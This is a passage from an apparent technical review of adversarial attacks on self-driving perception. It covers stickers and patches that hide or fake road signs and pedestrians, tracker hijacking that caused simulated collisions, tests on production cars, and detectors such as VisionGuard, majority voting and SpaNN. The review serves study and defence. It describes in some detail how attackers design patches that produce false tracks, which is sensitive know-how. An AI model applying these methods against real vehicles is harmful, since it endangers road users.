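Jia and colleagues conclude that a hiding attack needs a success rate above 98%, because a single detection in 60 frames (a success rate of 59/60, or 98.3%) keeps the track alive. But if misses are independent, an attack that succeeds on 98% of frames would still fail to produce 60 misses in a row 70% of the time. The attacker usually has more than 60 frames, though. Over 120 frames, the chance of at least one unbroken run of 60 misses is $p^{60}\,(1+60(1-p))$, where $p$ is the success rate per frame. This is 65% at $p=0.98$ and 1.3% at $p=0.9$.

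The reserved age matters more than either refinement. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) took $H=4$ and $R=6$ from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and $H=3$ and $R=5$ from Autoware, another open-source system. With a reserved age of 6, an attack that works in 90% of frames would delete the track more often than not. The 98% requirement applies to one cautious setting, and Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems usually use smaller values.

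### Why misses come in runs

Treating a detector's misses in successive frames as independent is convenient but a poor assumption. At 30 miles per hour and 30 frames per second, a car moves about 45 centimetres between frames. At 20 metres from a sign, that movement enlarges the sign's image by about 2%, and the angle, light and background hardly change. A detector that misses the sign in one frame will therefore probably miss it in the next.

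Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how misses depend on distance. They printed stop signs carrying several published attacks, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4, in nine distance ranges with at least 400 frames each. One attack was the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, aimed at YOLOv2, an early version of YOLO:

| Distance in metres | 4–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–45 |
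|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign missed | 0% | 0% | 28.7% | 68.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Stickered sign missed | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% |

The stickered sign's miss rate averages 71.2% over the nine ranges. A run of 60 misses is almost certain, because nearly all the frames beyond 20 metres are misses. If misses were independent and occurred at the average rate, such a run would happen about once in 700 million tries.

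But the detector also missed the clean sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. The clean sign has an "attack success rate" of 66.4% when counted the same way, so most of the 71.2% reflects YOLOv2's short range rather than the stickers. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector even found the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

A run of misses can also happen close to the car, where it is far more dangerous. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a patch printed on A4 paper as a car with a camera approached. The object detector failed completely to find the person, whom it had detected with a confidence above 0.9 when the paper was blank. The experiment compared patches by how long the person stayed undetected, which is a better guide to how a tracker will behave than the share of frames in which the detector misses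 the person.

### Moving a track instead of erasing it

An attacker can exploit the tracker's error correction instead of hiding an object for two seconds. Jia and colleagues call this tracker hijacking. For a few frames, the attack removes the real box from the object detector's output and adds a fake one of similar shape, slightly to one side. The fake box must be close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track, but far enough away to give that track a false velocity.

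Suppose the car ahead has a box 100 pixels wide, centred at position 0 and not moving sideways, and the tracker accepts any match with an overlap of at least 0.3. A fake box of the same size at position 50 overlaps the real one by 50/150, or 0.33, so the tracker accepts it. Suppose the filter then adds half the difference between the detected and predicted positions to both the track's position and its velocity. The track is now at 25, moving at 25 pixels per frame, and its next predicted position is 50. If the attack stops here, the real box still overlaps the prediction by 0.33, and the track moves back to the car. If the attacker adds a second fake box at 100, the track moves to 75 with a velocity of 50, and its next predicted position is 125, where it no longer overlaps the real box at 0.

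From then on, the tracker's output will be wrong even if the object detector works perfectly. The hijacked track drifts without a matching box until its reserved age runs out, which takes two seconds at the recommended setting. The real car has no track until the detector has found it in six more frames, which takes 0.2 seconds. A patch on a parked car could send its track into the lane and make the vehicle behind brake unnecessarily, while one on the car ahead could send its track off the road, so that the vehicle behind fails to brake.

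Jia and colleagues tested this with YOLOv3 on 20 clips hand-picked from 100 random clips of recorded driving. A hijack took two to three frames on average. A single frame was enough in 30% to 50% of cases at two common settings of the filter, and an attack that controlled three frames in a row succeeded nearly every time. Erasing the box for fewer than $R$ frames succeeded at most about 25% of the time, and only because the vehicle sometimes turned while the box was missing, so that the prediction no longer fitted.

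These were digital tests. The 2025 version of *ControlLoc*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, reports that the earlier team specified the positions of the fake boxes by hand rather than getting them from an attacked object detector. When the *ControlLoc* team generated patches by the earlier method, the hijack succeeded in 20.69% of digital tests and in none of the physical ones. The near-perfect result is therefore good evidence of how a tracker responds to well-placed false boxes, but not of how easily a patch can produce them.

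*ControlLoc* improves the patch itself. It first searches for the best place on the vehicle, then optimises the boxes' confidence scores until the real box disappears and the fake one survives, and finally adjusts the fake box's position and shape. Optimising everything at once had failed because the goals conflicted. The 2024 version combined four object detectors with four trackers and reported a digital success rate of 98.1%, with an average of 2.8 attacked frames. Apollo's tracker was the hardest to hijack, but the attack still succeeded 96.9% of the time.

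The physical tests in the 2025 version used a monitor on the back of a car, because a printed patch cannot change from frame to frame. Four or five attacking frames inside an ordinary advertising video were enough, and the hijack succeeded in 79% of tests. In a simulator running Apollo, the attack caused collisions in 72.5% of runs and needless emergency stops in 96.3%. The attacker needed full access to the object detector, but not to the tracker's code.

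*Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) proposes an attack detector that counts only attacks lasting longer than the reserved age, on the grounds that the tracker absorbs shorter ones. Hijacking undermines this reasoning, because a three-frame attack would be too short to count but would still leave a false track.

### Does the car run the stop sign?

Wang, Luo and colleagues fed their measured detection rates into a driving simulator, together with a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's planner and standard steering and braking controls. They tested five combinations of attack and object detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs for each condition. In the conditions where the car reliably stopped for a clean sign, it never crossed the stop line when the sign was attacked.

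The attacks failed to hide the sign while the simulated car still had room to stop, which took about 15 metres from 30 miles per hour. One attack, SIB, hid the sign in 53.1% of frames overall, but between 15 and 20 metres the object detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. The car therefore had a track of the sign in time to brake.

That zero violation rate depends on hard braking. At 35 miles per hour, a car that decelerates at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 20 metres, while one that decelerates at 3.4 needs about 36 and must therefore recognise the sign from much further away. With the gentler braking, an unmodified attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs under Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% under Autoware's. The true violation rates could be higher, because the simulator dropped detections at random within each distance range, whereas real misses probably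 cluster.

The team then redesigned the attacks around the car's behaviour. Earlier attacks sampled the sign's image size uniformly from a range during optimisation. The width of the image, $s$, is inversely proportional to distance, so at constant speed the number of frames at each width is proportional to $1/s^2$, and most frames show a small sign. The redesigned attacks sample sizes in that proportion and leave out distances at which the car can no longer stop, since hiding the sign there achieves nothing.

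The redesigned attacks had per-frame success rates of 62% to 88%, compared with 41% to 71% for the original attacks. The effect on driving was much greater. Across six combinations of attack and speed in which the original attacks had caused no violations, the redesigned ones caused them in 10% to 100% of runs, about 72% on average.

Pedestrians were easier to hide than signs. In the same simulator, an existing adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs, and a redesigned one in 82%. Wang, Luo and colleagues give no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt. That baseline would have been useful because YOLOv2 did poorly even with clean stop signs at a distance.

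*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some patches cause errors that lead to unsafe driving, so its experiments insert these errors directly into the network's output. This is a sensible way to test emergency braking, but the resulting accident rates assume that the patch has already caused these errors.

### Production cars that remember signs

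Researchers have tested printed attacks on production cars since at least 2019, when *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system on the road. For years, each such test covered only one vehicle model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from a list of five, without revealing which four. The list comprised the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One of the tested cars recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. They reproduced three hiding attacks: the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, SIB, and a 2022 attack called FTE. They had no access to the cars' own networks, so they optimised each attack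 against YOLOv5 and against Faster R-CNN. They then drove past every printed sign three times on the roof of a car park.

That made 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign. The attack failed on all three runs in 28 of them and succeeded on all three in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against networks the attacks had not been optimised for. FTE fooled none of these cars, although its original paper reported that it had fooled an unnamed commercial car.

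With only three runs per test, the individual results are weak evidence, because an attack that worked half the time would still fail all three runs in one test out of eight. The overall result of 84 failures in 90 runs is convincing. However, the team drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, which favoured the cars by giving their cameras far longer to find a sign than they would have on a road.

Wang, Xie and colleagues then found that some of the cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears, which they call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, and cleared it only after passing its position. A typical tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

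They suggest that this memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed. It cannot be the only one, because the car without the memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. The attacks may also have failed because the unknown networks inside the cars differ too much from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

### One moment is enough, or every moment counts

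Whatever its part in those failures, a memory of this kind changes how to measure success. A hiding attack has to work at every moment when the system could memorise the sign, whereas a creation attack has to work only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues express this as

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f^{\,i}_{\mathrm{HA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f^{\,i}_{\mathrm{AA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

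SysHA is the estimated system-level success rate of a hiding attack, and SysAA is the same rate for a creation ("appearing") attack. The distance $d$ over which the object detector can find the sign is divided into $n$ equal segments, and $f^{\,i}$ is the attack's per-frame success rate in segment $i$. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise a sign, so it has $d/(vt)$ separate chances to memorise the sign during the approach.

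With five chances and a success rate of 50% at each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the creation attack 97%. When both have the same success rate per frame, hiding is never easier than creation, provided the approach allows at least one chance. Under the same formula, the low speed of the test runs also matters a great deal. If a sign is detectable from 30 metres and the car needs a second to memorise it, the car has about 13 chances at 5 miles per hour and fewer than three at 25. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would then hide the sign on 24% of the slower approaches and 75% of the faster ones.

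The team applied the measure to printed stop signs filmed from up to 30 metres, averaging over several speeds and memorisation times:

| Hiding attack | Known network: per frame | Known network: system level | Six other networks: per frame | Six other networks: system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

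The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues do better at system level against networks they were not designed for. Their success per frame is lower on average against those networks, but it varies less along the road, and a hiding attack fails if the stickers work poorly over even one stretch. Against the network they were designed for, that stretch was between 5 and 10 metres, where they hid the sign in only 10% of frames.

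The version of SIB that makes the detector report a nonexistent stop sign succeeded per frame only about a third as often as the hiding version on the known network. At system level, however, it succeeds 87.6% of the time, against 45.1% for hiding. A refinement to another creation attack raised its per-frame success rate by 22 percentage points but adds less than two points at system level, because the simpler version already succeeds 98.2% of the time.

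These estimates probably overstate how well hiding attacks work. If the object detector misses the sign in 60% of a segment's frames, the formula assigns a 60% chance that the system won't memorise the sign, although detections in the other 40% might easily be enough for the system to store it.

The effect of a misclassification attack depends on whether the car replaces a sign's earlier label with a later one, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. If the car keeps the earlier label, the most distant readings determine the result. The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers described earlier would work well against such a car, since their wrong label was steady at a distance and failed only close to the sign. If the car replaces earlier labels, the speed limit it uses depends on the last reading before it passes the sign.

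A more recent test on production cars supports the prediction that creation is easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or logos but that sign recognition systems detect as signs. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of the runs, the display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that did not exist. Only 21% of the people who looked at the team's pictures thought they contained a real sign. The team did not test whether the cars would have braked for the false signs.

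Even a creation attack has to work early enough to affect the car's decision. In simulation, the same method made a car stop needlessly in all ten runs, while three older attacks never did. Ma and colleagues explain that the object detector recognised the older patterns only at short range, which was too late. In a separate outdoor comparison, one of the older patterns worked from about 15 metres and the new one from 30.

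Tracking and sign memory therefore act as a partial defence, although their designers meant them to handle missed detections, not attacks. These systems discard many brief errors, but an error that gets past them can last much longer than the attack that caused it. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that a defence against a hiding attack needs to restore the sign only long enough for the car to memorise it, while a defence against a creation attack has to suppress the false sign at every moment until the car has passed.

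## Testing each frame for an attack and taking a majority vote

The simplest attack detectors for image sequences check each frame separately and take a majority vote, raising an alarm if at least half of the recent frames look manipulated. Any single-image attack detector can check the frames, so accuracy depends on how often that detector errs and whether its errors tend to occur together.

### Comparing a frame with an altered copy

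VG, short for VisionGuard, is a single-image attack detector for classifiers. (An unrelated system from 2024 has the same name.) Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems*, start from the observation that an adversarial pattern is often more fragile than the object it covers. VG therefore doesn't search for a sticker. It alters the image in a way that would not change a person's reading of it, and measures how far the classifier's output moves:

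1. The classifier processes the frame $x$ and outputs a probability for each label, written $g(x)$.
2. VG transforms the frame into an altered copy $x'$.
3. The classifier processes the copy and outputs $g(x')$.
4. VG computes the difference between the two outputs and flags the frame if the difference reaches a threshold $\tau$.

The best transformation depends on the attack. Brightening the image makes black stickers fade, so VG uses it for signs. For digital noise, VG uses JPEG compression at a high quality setting. *VisionGuard*, a shorter abstract on the same project, argues that compression should preserve real images better than attacked ones because engineers have spent more than 50 years designing it for real images.

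VG measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical outputs and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g(x),g(x')\big)=\sum_{c} g_c(x)\,\ln\frac{g_c(x)}{g_c(x')}$$

Here $g_c$ is the probability of label $c$. The divergence changes if the two outputs swap places, so VG computes it both ways and keeps the smaller value. Suppose a classifier knows only three signs and gives these outputs:

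| | Stop | Speed limit 35 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickered stop sign, as recorded | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| The same frame, brightened | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Clean stop sign, as recorded | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The same frame, brightened | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

For the stickered sign, the divergence from the first output to the second is

$$0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.70}+0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.20}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}=-0.19+1.23-0.03\approx 1.00$$

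It is 1.14 in the other direction, so VG keeps the smaller value, 1.00. The two values for the clean sign are 0.037 and 0.044, and VG keeps 0.037. VG flags the stickered frame and passes the clean one at a threshold of 0.43, which Kantaros and colleagues chose for one of their classifiers. Keeping the smaller value makes alarms less frequent. Kaur and colleagues mention a later finding that the larger value works better, but they kept the original rule.

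To choose thresholds, Kantaros and colleagues built a collection called AdvNet from 2,645 photos of clean American road signs and 4,007 of signs with stickers, which they made using Eykholt and colleagues' method. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. For LISA-CNN, the classifier of American signs from the original sticker experiments, the AUC was 89.4% with brightening but only 66.4% with compression. VG therefore depends more on the type of attack than its designers suggest, because someone has to choose the transformation. At the threshold of 0.43, VG flagged 80% of the attacked images and 19% of the clean ones.

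Some of the missed attacks were harmless. LISA-CNN still classified about 32% of the stickered signs correctly, and VG has less of a change to detect in frames where the stickers don't cause a misclassification.

VG did better on frames from the original drive-by recordings, where it flagged all 42 attacked frames and none of the 33 clean ones. Some of the attacked frames showed the altered poster whose wrong label never changed during the drive. VG could still flag these because it makes its own change and observes the effect. The sample is very small, though. Zero false alarms in 33 independent frames would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 9%, and frames from the same drive are not independent.

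A more serious weakness is that these tests assume an attacker who doesn't know about VG. Kantaros and colleagues argue that optimising against both the classifier and the defence takes too long to do in real time. That may be true of digital noise that an attacker recomputes for each frame, but an attacker can spend several days designing a sticker. Attackers who use EOT already average over random brightness levels, so they could widen that range until the classifier still gives the wrong label after VG brightens the image.

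In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten proposed detectors for attacks on single images and evaded all of them by adding the detector to the attacker's objective.

### From one frame to a vote

VG*, the extension by Kaur and colleagues, runs VG on the newest frame and on $T$ earlier frames of the same object. Let $\hat f(x_n)$ be 1 if VG flags frame $n$ and 0 otherwise. VG* computes the flagged share

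$$s(x_t)=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{n=t-T}^{t}\hat f(x_n)$$

and labels the newest frame as attacked if $s\ge 0.5$. (The published formula divides by $T$ although it adds up $T+1$ results. The difference matters only for very short windows.) With $T=3$, for example, two flagged frames out of four are enough for an alarm. The vote itself takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second, and VG's check of each frame takes 0.018 seconds, so a car could keep up with a camera running at 55 frames per second.

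The frames must all show the same object, so the method assumes perfect tracking. Tracking was easy in the test videos because each contained a single sign. At a junction with several signs, a tracking error would mix votes about a clean sign with votes about an attacked one.

VG* also needs the object detector to find the sign. A successful hiding attack leaves no box to crop and no frames to vote on, so VG* defends only against misclassification.

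Kaur and colleagues suggest two variations that they did not test. One gives more weight to important frames, such as those recorded close to the sign. The other checks each frame with several attack detectors or classifiers, which might help more than adding frames if the methods make different mistakes.

### How many frames the vote needs

Kaur and colleagues derive a window length at which the vote is sure to be more accurate than a single frame. Let $p$ be the chance that VG is right about one frame, and assume that its results on different frames are independent and that $p$ is above one half. Out of $L$ frames, VG is right about $Y$ of them, and $Y$ is $Lp$ on average. The vote can go wrong only if $Y$ falls to $L/2$ or lower, which is a shortfall of at least

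$$a=Lp-\frac{L}{2}=\frac{L(2p-1)}{2}$$

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent results strays that far from its average:

$$P\big(|Y-Lp|\ge a\big)\le 2e^{-2a^2/L}=2e^{-L(2p-1)^2/2}$$

The vote beats a single frame if this limit is smaller than $1-p$, the chance of an error on one frame. Taking logarithms and solving for $L$ gives

$$L>\frac{2\,[\ln 2-\ln(1-p)]}{(2p-1)^2}$$

At $p=0.6$ the numerator is $2\ln 5=3.22$ and the denominator is 0.04, so the condition requires more than 80.5 frames. At $p=0.9$ it requires more than 9.4. A figure caption in the paper gives 40.24 and 4.69, about half the correct values, probably because the plotted curve omits the leading factor of 2.

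Even the correct numbers are a poor guide to choosing a window. The condition is sufficient but not necessary: it identifies lengths that certainly work, while much shorter windows may work too. For three independent votes, the exact chance of a correct majority is

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=3p^2-2p^3$$

With three frames, this probability is 0.648 at $p=0.6$ and 0.972 at $p=0.9$, higher than with one frame in both cases. The improvement over a single frame is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive for every $p$ between one half and one.

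The two answers differ because the inequality is loose. With 81 frames at $p=0.6$, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the vote is right 60.4% of the time, whereas the exact figure is about 97%. The derivation also counts cases in which VG is right unusually often, and dropping those lowers the requirement from 80.5 frames to 45.8. Kaur and colleagues nevertheless advise designers to make the window longer than their bound. At 30 frames per second and $p=0.6$, that means waiting 2.7 seconds, even though the vote would start to help at the third frame if the frames really were independent.

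### Why thirty frames may be worth three

VG's errors come in runs, as an object detector's misses do, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If brightening fails to weaken the sticker's effect in one frame, it will probably fail in the next.

As an extreme case, suppose 30 frames fall into three groups of ten, and VG always gives the same result for every frame in a group. The vote then has only three independent results to count. If VG is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for 30 independent frames.

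A standard formula covers less extreme cases. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results on any two frames, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always agree. The average of $n$ such results is only as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n=30$ and $\rho=0.31$, the denominator is 10 and $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 3. More frames would hardly help, since $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 3.2.

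A more realistic model lets the correlation fade with time. If it is 0.85 between neighbouring frames, 0.85² between frames two apart, and so on, then 30 frames are again equivalent to about three independent ones, but 300 frames are equivalent to about 25. When a car approaches a real sign, the errors probably combine the two patterns. A longer window averages out errors caused by blur, glare and viewing angle, which change along the road, but no window is long enough to average out errors caused by the sign and the sticker, which stay the same throughout.

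### Road signs filmed on approach

Kaur and colleagues used a phone to film stop, yield and 35-mile-per-hour speed limit signs in daylight, with and without stickers. The videos averaged 12 seconds at 30 frames per second and began about 15 metres from the sign. They used two classifiers that other researchers had trained, LISA-CNN on American road signs and GTSRB-CNN on German ones. They had no German signs to film, so they tested GTSRB-CNN only on American stop signs.

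They compared VG with two earlier single-image methods, both from 2018, and applied the same majority vote to all three. For each layer of the classifier, the Mahalanobis method fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the values that the training images of each class produce, then measures how far a new image's values lie from the centre of the nearest distribution. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions in which the training images vary little. The final score is a weighted sum of the distances over the layers.

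The entropy method resembles VG but uses noise reduction as its transformation. It first computes the entropy of the image, which is high if the pixel values are spread over many levels:

$$H=-\sum_{i=0}^{255}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with value $i$. The entropy determines how coarsely the method rounds the pixel values. If the entropy remains high after rounding, the method also smooths the image. It then flags the frame if the classifier's label has changed.

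These are the shares of frames that each method labelled correctly as clean or attacked with LISA-CNN. Each cell gives the result for single frames, then for a vote with $T=30$, then for a vote over all the frames so far:

| Sign | VG (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | Entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop | 87.4 → 90.4 → 93.0 | 97.4 → 99.8 → 99.8 | 86.8 → 93.8 → 93.8 |
| Clean speed limit | 85.4 → 95.8 → 98.6 | 72.0 → 93.8 → 99.2 | 48.2 → 44.6 → 40.4 |
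| Clean yield | 92.6 → 100 → 100 | 61.8 → 54.6 → 60.0 | 95.8 → 99.6 → 99.6 |
| Attacked stop | 97.3 → 99.8 → 99.8 | 83.7 → 95.2 → 98.3 | 92.7 → 99.7 → 100 |
| Attacked speed limit | 95.8 → 97.8 → 97.8 | 82.2 → 98.4 → 99.2 | 34.0 → 26.6 → 11.2 |
| Attacked yield | 86.3 → 90.2 → 83.3 | 34.0 → 33.3 → 33.3 | 68.5 → 72.7 → 77.2 |

Voting with $T=30$ improved VG in all six cases, but the gains were modest and much smaller than they would have been with independent frames. In three of the cases, VG did worse with about 30 frames than it would have with three independent ones. It reached 90.4% rather than 95.6% on clean stop signs (up from 87.4% without voting), 97.8% rather than 99.5% on attacked speed limit signs, and 90.2% rather than 94.9% on attacked yield signs.

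A majority vote amplifies whichever result is more common, so it makes detection worse when most single frames are wrong. The entropy method recognised the attack on speed limit signs in 34% of single frames, and voting over all frames reduced that to 11.2%. The low single-frame rate makes sense because light smoothing removes faint noise but leaves a large sticker in place, so the label doesn't change. Correlation between frames made the drop smaller. A vote with $T=30$ was right 26.6% of the time, but would have been right only about 3% of the time if the frames were independent.

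VG's result on attacked yield signs is more puzzling, since it was right about 86.3% of single frames, but voting over all frames lowered its accuracy to 83.3%. One explanation is that the average combines easy videos with a hard one. The vote would be right five sixths of the time, or 83.3%, if it judged five videos correctly and a sixth wrongly. In the sixth video, VG would have been wrong about most frames, so the vote would have overruled the few correct results.

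The Mahalanobis results on clean yield signs fit the same explanation. Suppose, as an invented example, that the method was right about 95% of the frames in three videos and 12% in two others. Its average over the five videos would be 61.8%, and a vote over many frames would be right about three of the five videos, or 60%, which are the two reported values. Kaur and colleagues instead suggest that the estimates may be inaccurate because they used only a few tens of frames. That is surprisingly few for 12-second videos, which contain about 360 frames each, and it makes every figure in the table less certain. They also suggest that stickered signs may not fit the bell-shaped clouds that the Mahalanobis method assumes.

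The majority vote's reliability therefore depends on the detector's per-frame accuracy for the particular sign ahead. A detector that classifies 86% of frames correctly on average may still misclassify most frames of one sign, and a longer voting window would then make the wrong result more likely.

With GTSRB-CNN, voting over all frames raised VG's accuracy from 85.8% to 93.0% on clean stop signs and from 77.2% to 97.2% on attacked ones. The entropy method did slightly better, reaching 99.6% and 98.3%, while the Mahalanobis method ended at 50% on attacked signs. No method was best everywhere. VG was the most consistent of the three, but the comparison was not quite even because the researchers set VG's threshold for LISA-CNN to flag 80% of the attacked AdvNet images with 19% false positives, and the Mahalanobis threshold to flag 50% with 8% false positives. They also tuned all three methods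 on AdvNet, whose signs carried the same kind of stickers as the signs in the videos.

The paper's appendix covers another attack, the "toaster" patch of Brown and colleagues, which the researchers pasted into single photographs. On one network, VG with brightening reached an AUC of 93.5% and the Mahalanobis method reached 84.5%. The entropy method flagged 97% of the patched photographs on that network, but also 32.5% of the clean ones. On three other networks, VG with brightening reached AUCs between 84.9% and 96.4%.

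### Newer methods that could supply the votes

VG works only with a classifier's probabilities. More recent methods search for the patch, often in images meant for an object detector. A majority vote could combine their results in the same way.

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) detects patches using the activations in a network's first layer, which measure how strongly each part of the image matches simple patterns. A patch tends to produce dense groups of strong activations. Earlier methods count an activation as strong if it exceeds one fixed threshold, which an attacker can learn and stay below. SpaNN applies 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the largest activation in the image. At each threshold, it counts the strong activations and their clusters, and measures the average distance between points in a cluster and how much that distance varies between clusters. A small neural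 network uses the resulting 80 numbers to decide whether the image contains a patch.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues compared SpaNN with several other methods. Themis looks for a dense region of strong activations and checks whether covering it changes the output. Jedi does something similar with regions of high entropy. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find patches. These are the accuracies on clean images and successful attacks combined:

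| Task and number of patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people (INRIA photographs), one per person | 90.2% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| Finding objects (Pascal VOC photographs), one per object | 86.1% | 80.5% | 65.2% | 56.7% |
| Classifying images (ImageNet), one | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% |
| Classifying images (ImageNet), two | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 75.8% |

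SpaNN can also detect patches that fail to change the network's output, with 92.1% accuracy on INRIA. This would help in a majority vote, because a detector that works only when the attack succeeds would miss the patch in the remaining frames. However, all of these tests used patches pasted into still photographs, so they don't show how well SpaNN detects printed patches or whether its errors persist from frame to frame.

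The team also attacked SpaNN with full knowledge of it. They optimised patches both to fool the object detector and to lower SpaNN's score, and varied the weight between these goals. As they put more weight on lowering SpaNN's score, the patches lost their effect on the object detector faster than SpaNN lost its ability to find them. This is stronger evidence than there is for VG, although it covers one form of adaptive attack against one object detector.

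NAPGuard's poor results seem to conflict with a larger comparison from two months later. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against 13 attacks and found that NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other method. The likely reason is the choice of patch. For the two object-finding tasks, the SpaNN team used a natural-looking patch made with an image generator. Zheng and colleagues also found such patches hard to remove. Against patches from the same generator, NAPGuard raised the score for finding people only from 71.2 to 74.0. Retraining it on a more varied set of patches raised its score against these patches to 85.7 on the test images. A single-image method may therefore fail on every frame of an object because its training images contained no similar patches.

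Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of printed patch from 3, 6 and 9 metres and from many angles. NAPGuard and a simple smoothing method continued to work. PAD, which had been among the best on digital images, often mistook people for patches, and at about 30 seconds per image it is far too slow for a car. The defences scored 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles. A car approaching a sign or a pedestrian records most of its frames from roughly that direction, so most of the votes would come from the angles at which the defences are weakest.

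The lack of suitable test data is another obstacle. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) identifies a shortage of patch collections for comparing attack detectors as a significant limit on progress. Zheng and colleagues had already released 94,000 images with 94 types of patch, made by pasting the patches into separate photographs. These images can be used to measure a detector's accuracy on single frames. Measuring how errors correlate across frames, which determines how much voting helps, requires recordings of the same attacked object from a moving camera.

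### Errors that voting cannot correct

A majority vote corrects occasional errors, but a capable attacker tries to cause errors that persist across frames. If an attacker who uses EOT also includes the attack detector's score in the average, the optimisation favours patterns that escape detection from every distance and angle. The detector then misses the attack in most frames, so the majority vote is wrong.

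Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, first tested a defence that limits unusually strong activations inside an object detector. It worked against patches of the usual size, but gave no significant benefit when the patches were 1.5 times as wide and the attacker knew of the defence. They then optimised a printed shirt and trousers against several defended models together, and filmed two people turning around in them. The undefended detector missed the wearer in 96.1% of the images. With any one of nine defences, including Jedi and NAPGuard, it still missed the wearer in more than 64%.

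Those figures measure whether the defence restored detection of the person, not whether it flagged a suspicious pattern, so NAPGuard might still have raised an alarm in some of the images. But a majority vote on whether a person is present would fail. If the object detector misses the wearer in 65% of frames, a vote over three independent frames misses them 72% of the time.

The alternative is to make detection in each frame more reliable. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained an object detector on images containing both small adversarial patches and faint noise over the whole picture. Against two kinds of adversarial clothing, it found people with average precisions of 60.2% and 56.4%, even though the attacks were adaptive. The first result was 29.7 percentage points better than the best earlier defence. This training gives a tracker more correct boxes, but it doesn't signal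 that an attack is happening.

A majority vote also ignores the order of the frames. VG* compares each frame only with its own brightened copy, so shuffling the frames in its window would not change the final result. It does not compare the classifier's labels across frames either. If a sign's label keeps changing, as the "LOVE" and "HATE" stop sign's did at close range, VG* still treats the sign as clean as long as brightening each frame leaves that frame's label unchanged.

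## Comparing each frame with what the previous frames predict

A street scene changes very little in a thirtieth of a second, and most of the change comes from camera and object movement. A program can therefore use earlier frames to estimate what the newest one should contain, and raise an alarm if the actual frame differs too much from the estimate. Unlike a majority vote, this check uses the order of the frames.

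### Optical flow and warping

Many of these checks start from optical flow. The flow at a pixel is a pair of numbers $(u,v)$, its apparent horizontal and vertical displacement from one frame to the next. Classical methods assume that a point on a surface keeps its brightness as it moves:

$$I(x,y,t)\approx I(x+u,\;y+v,\;t+1)$$

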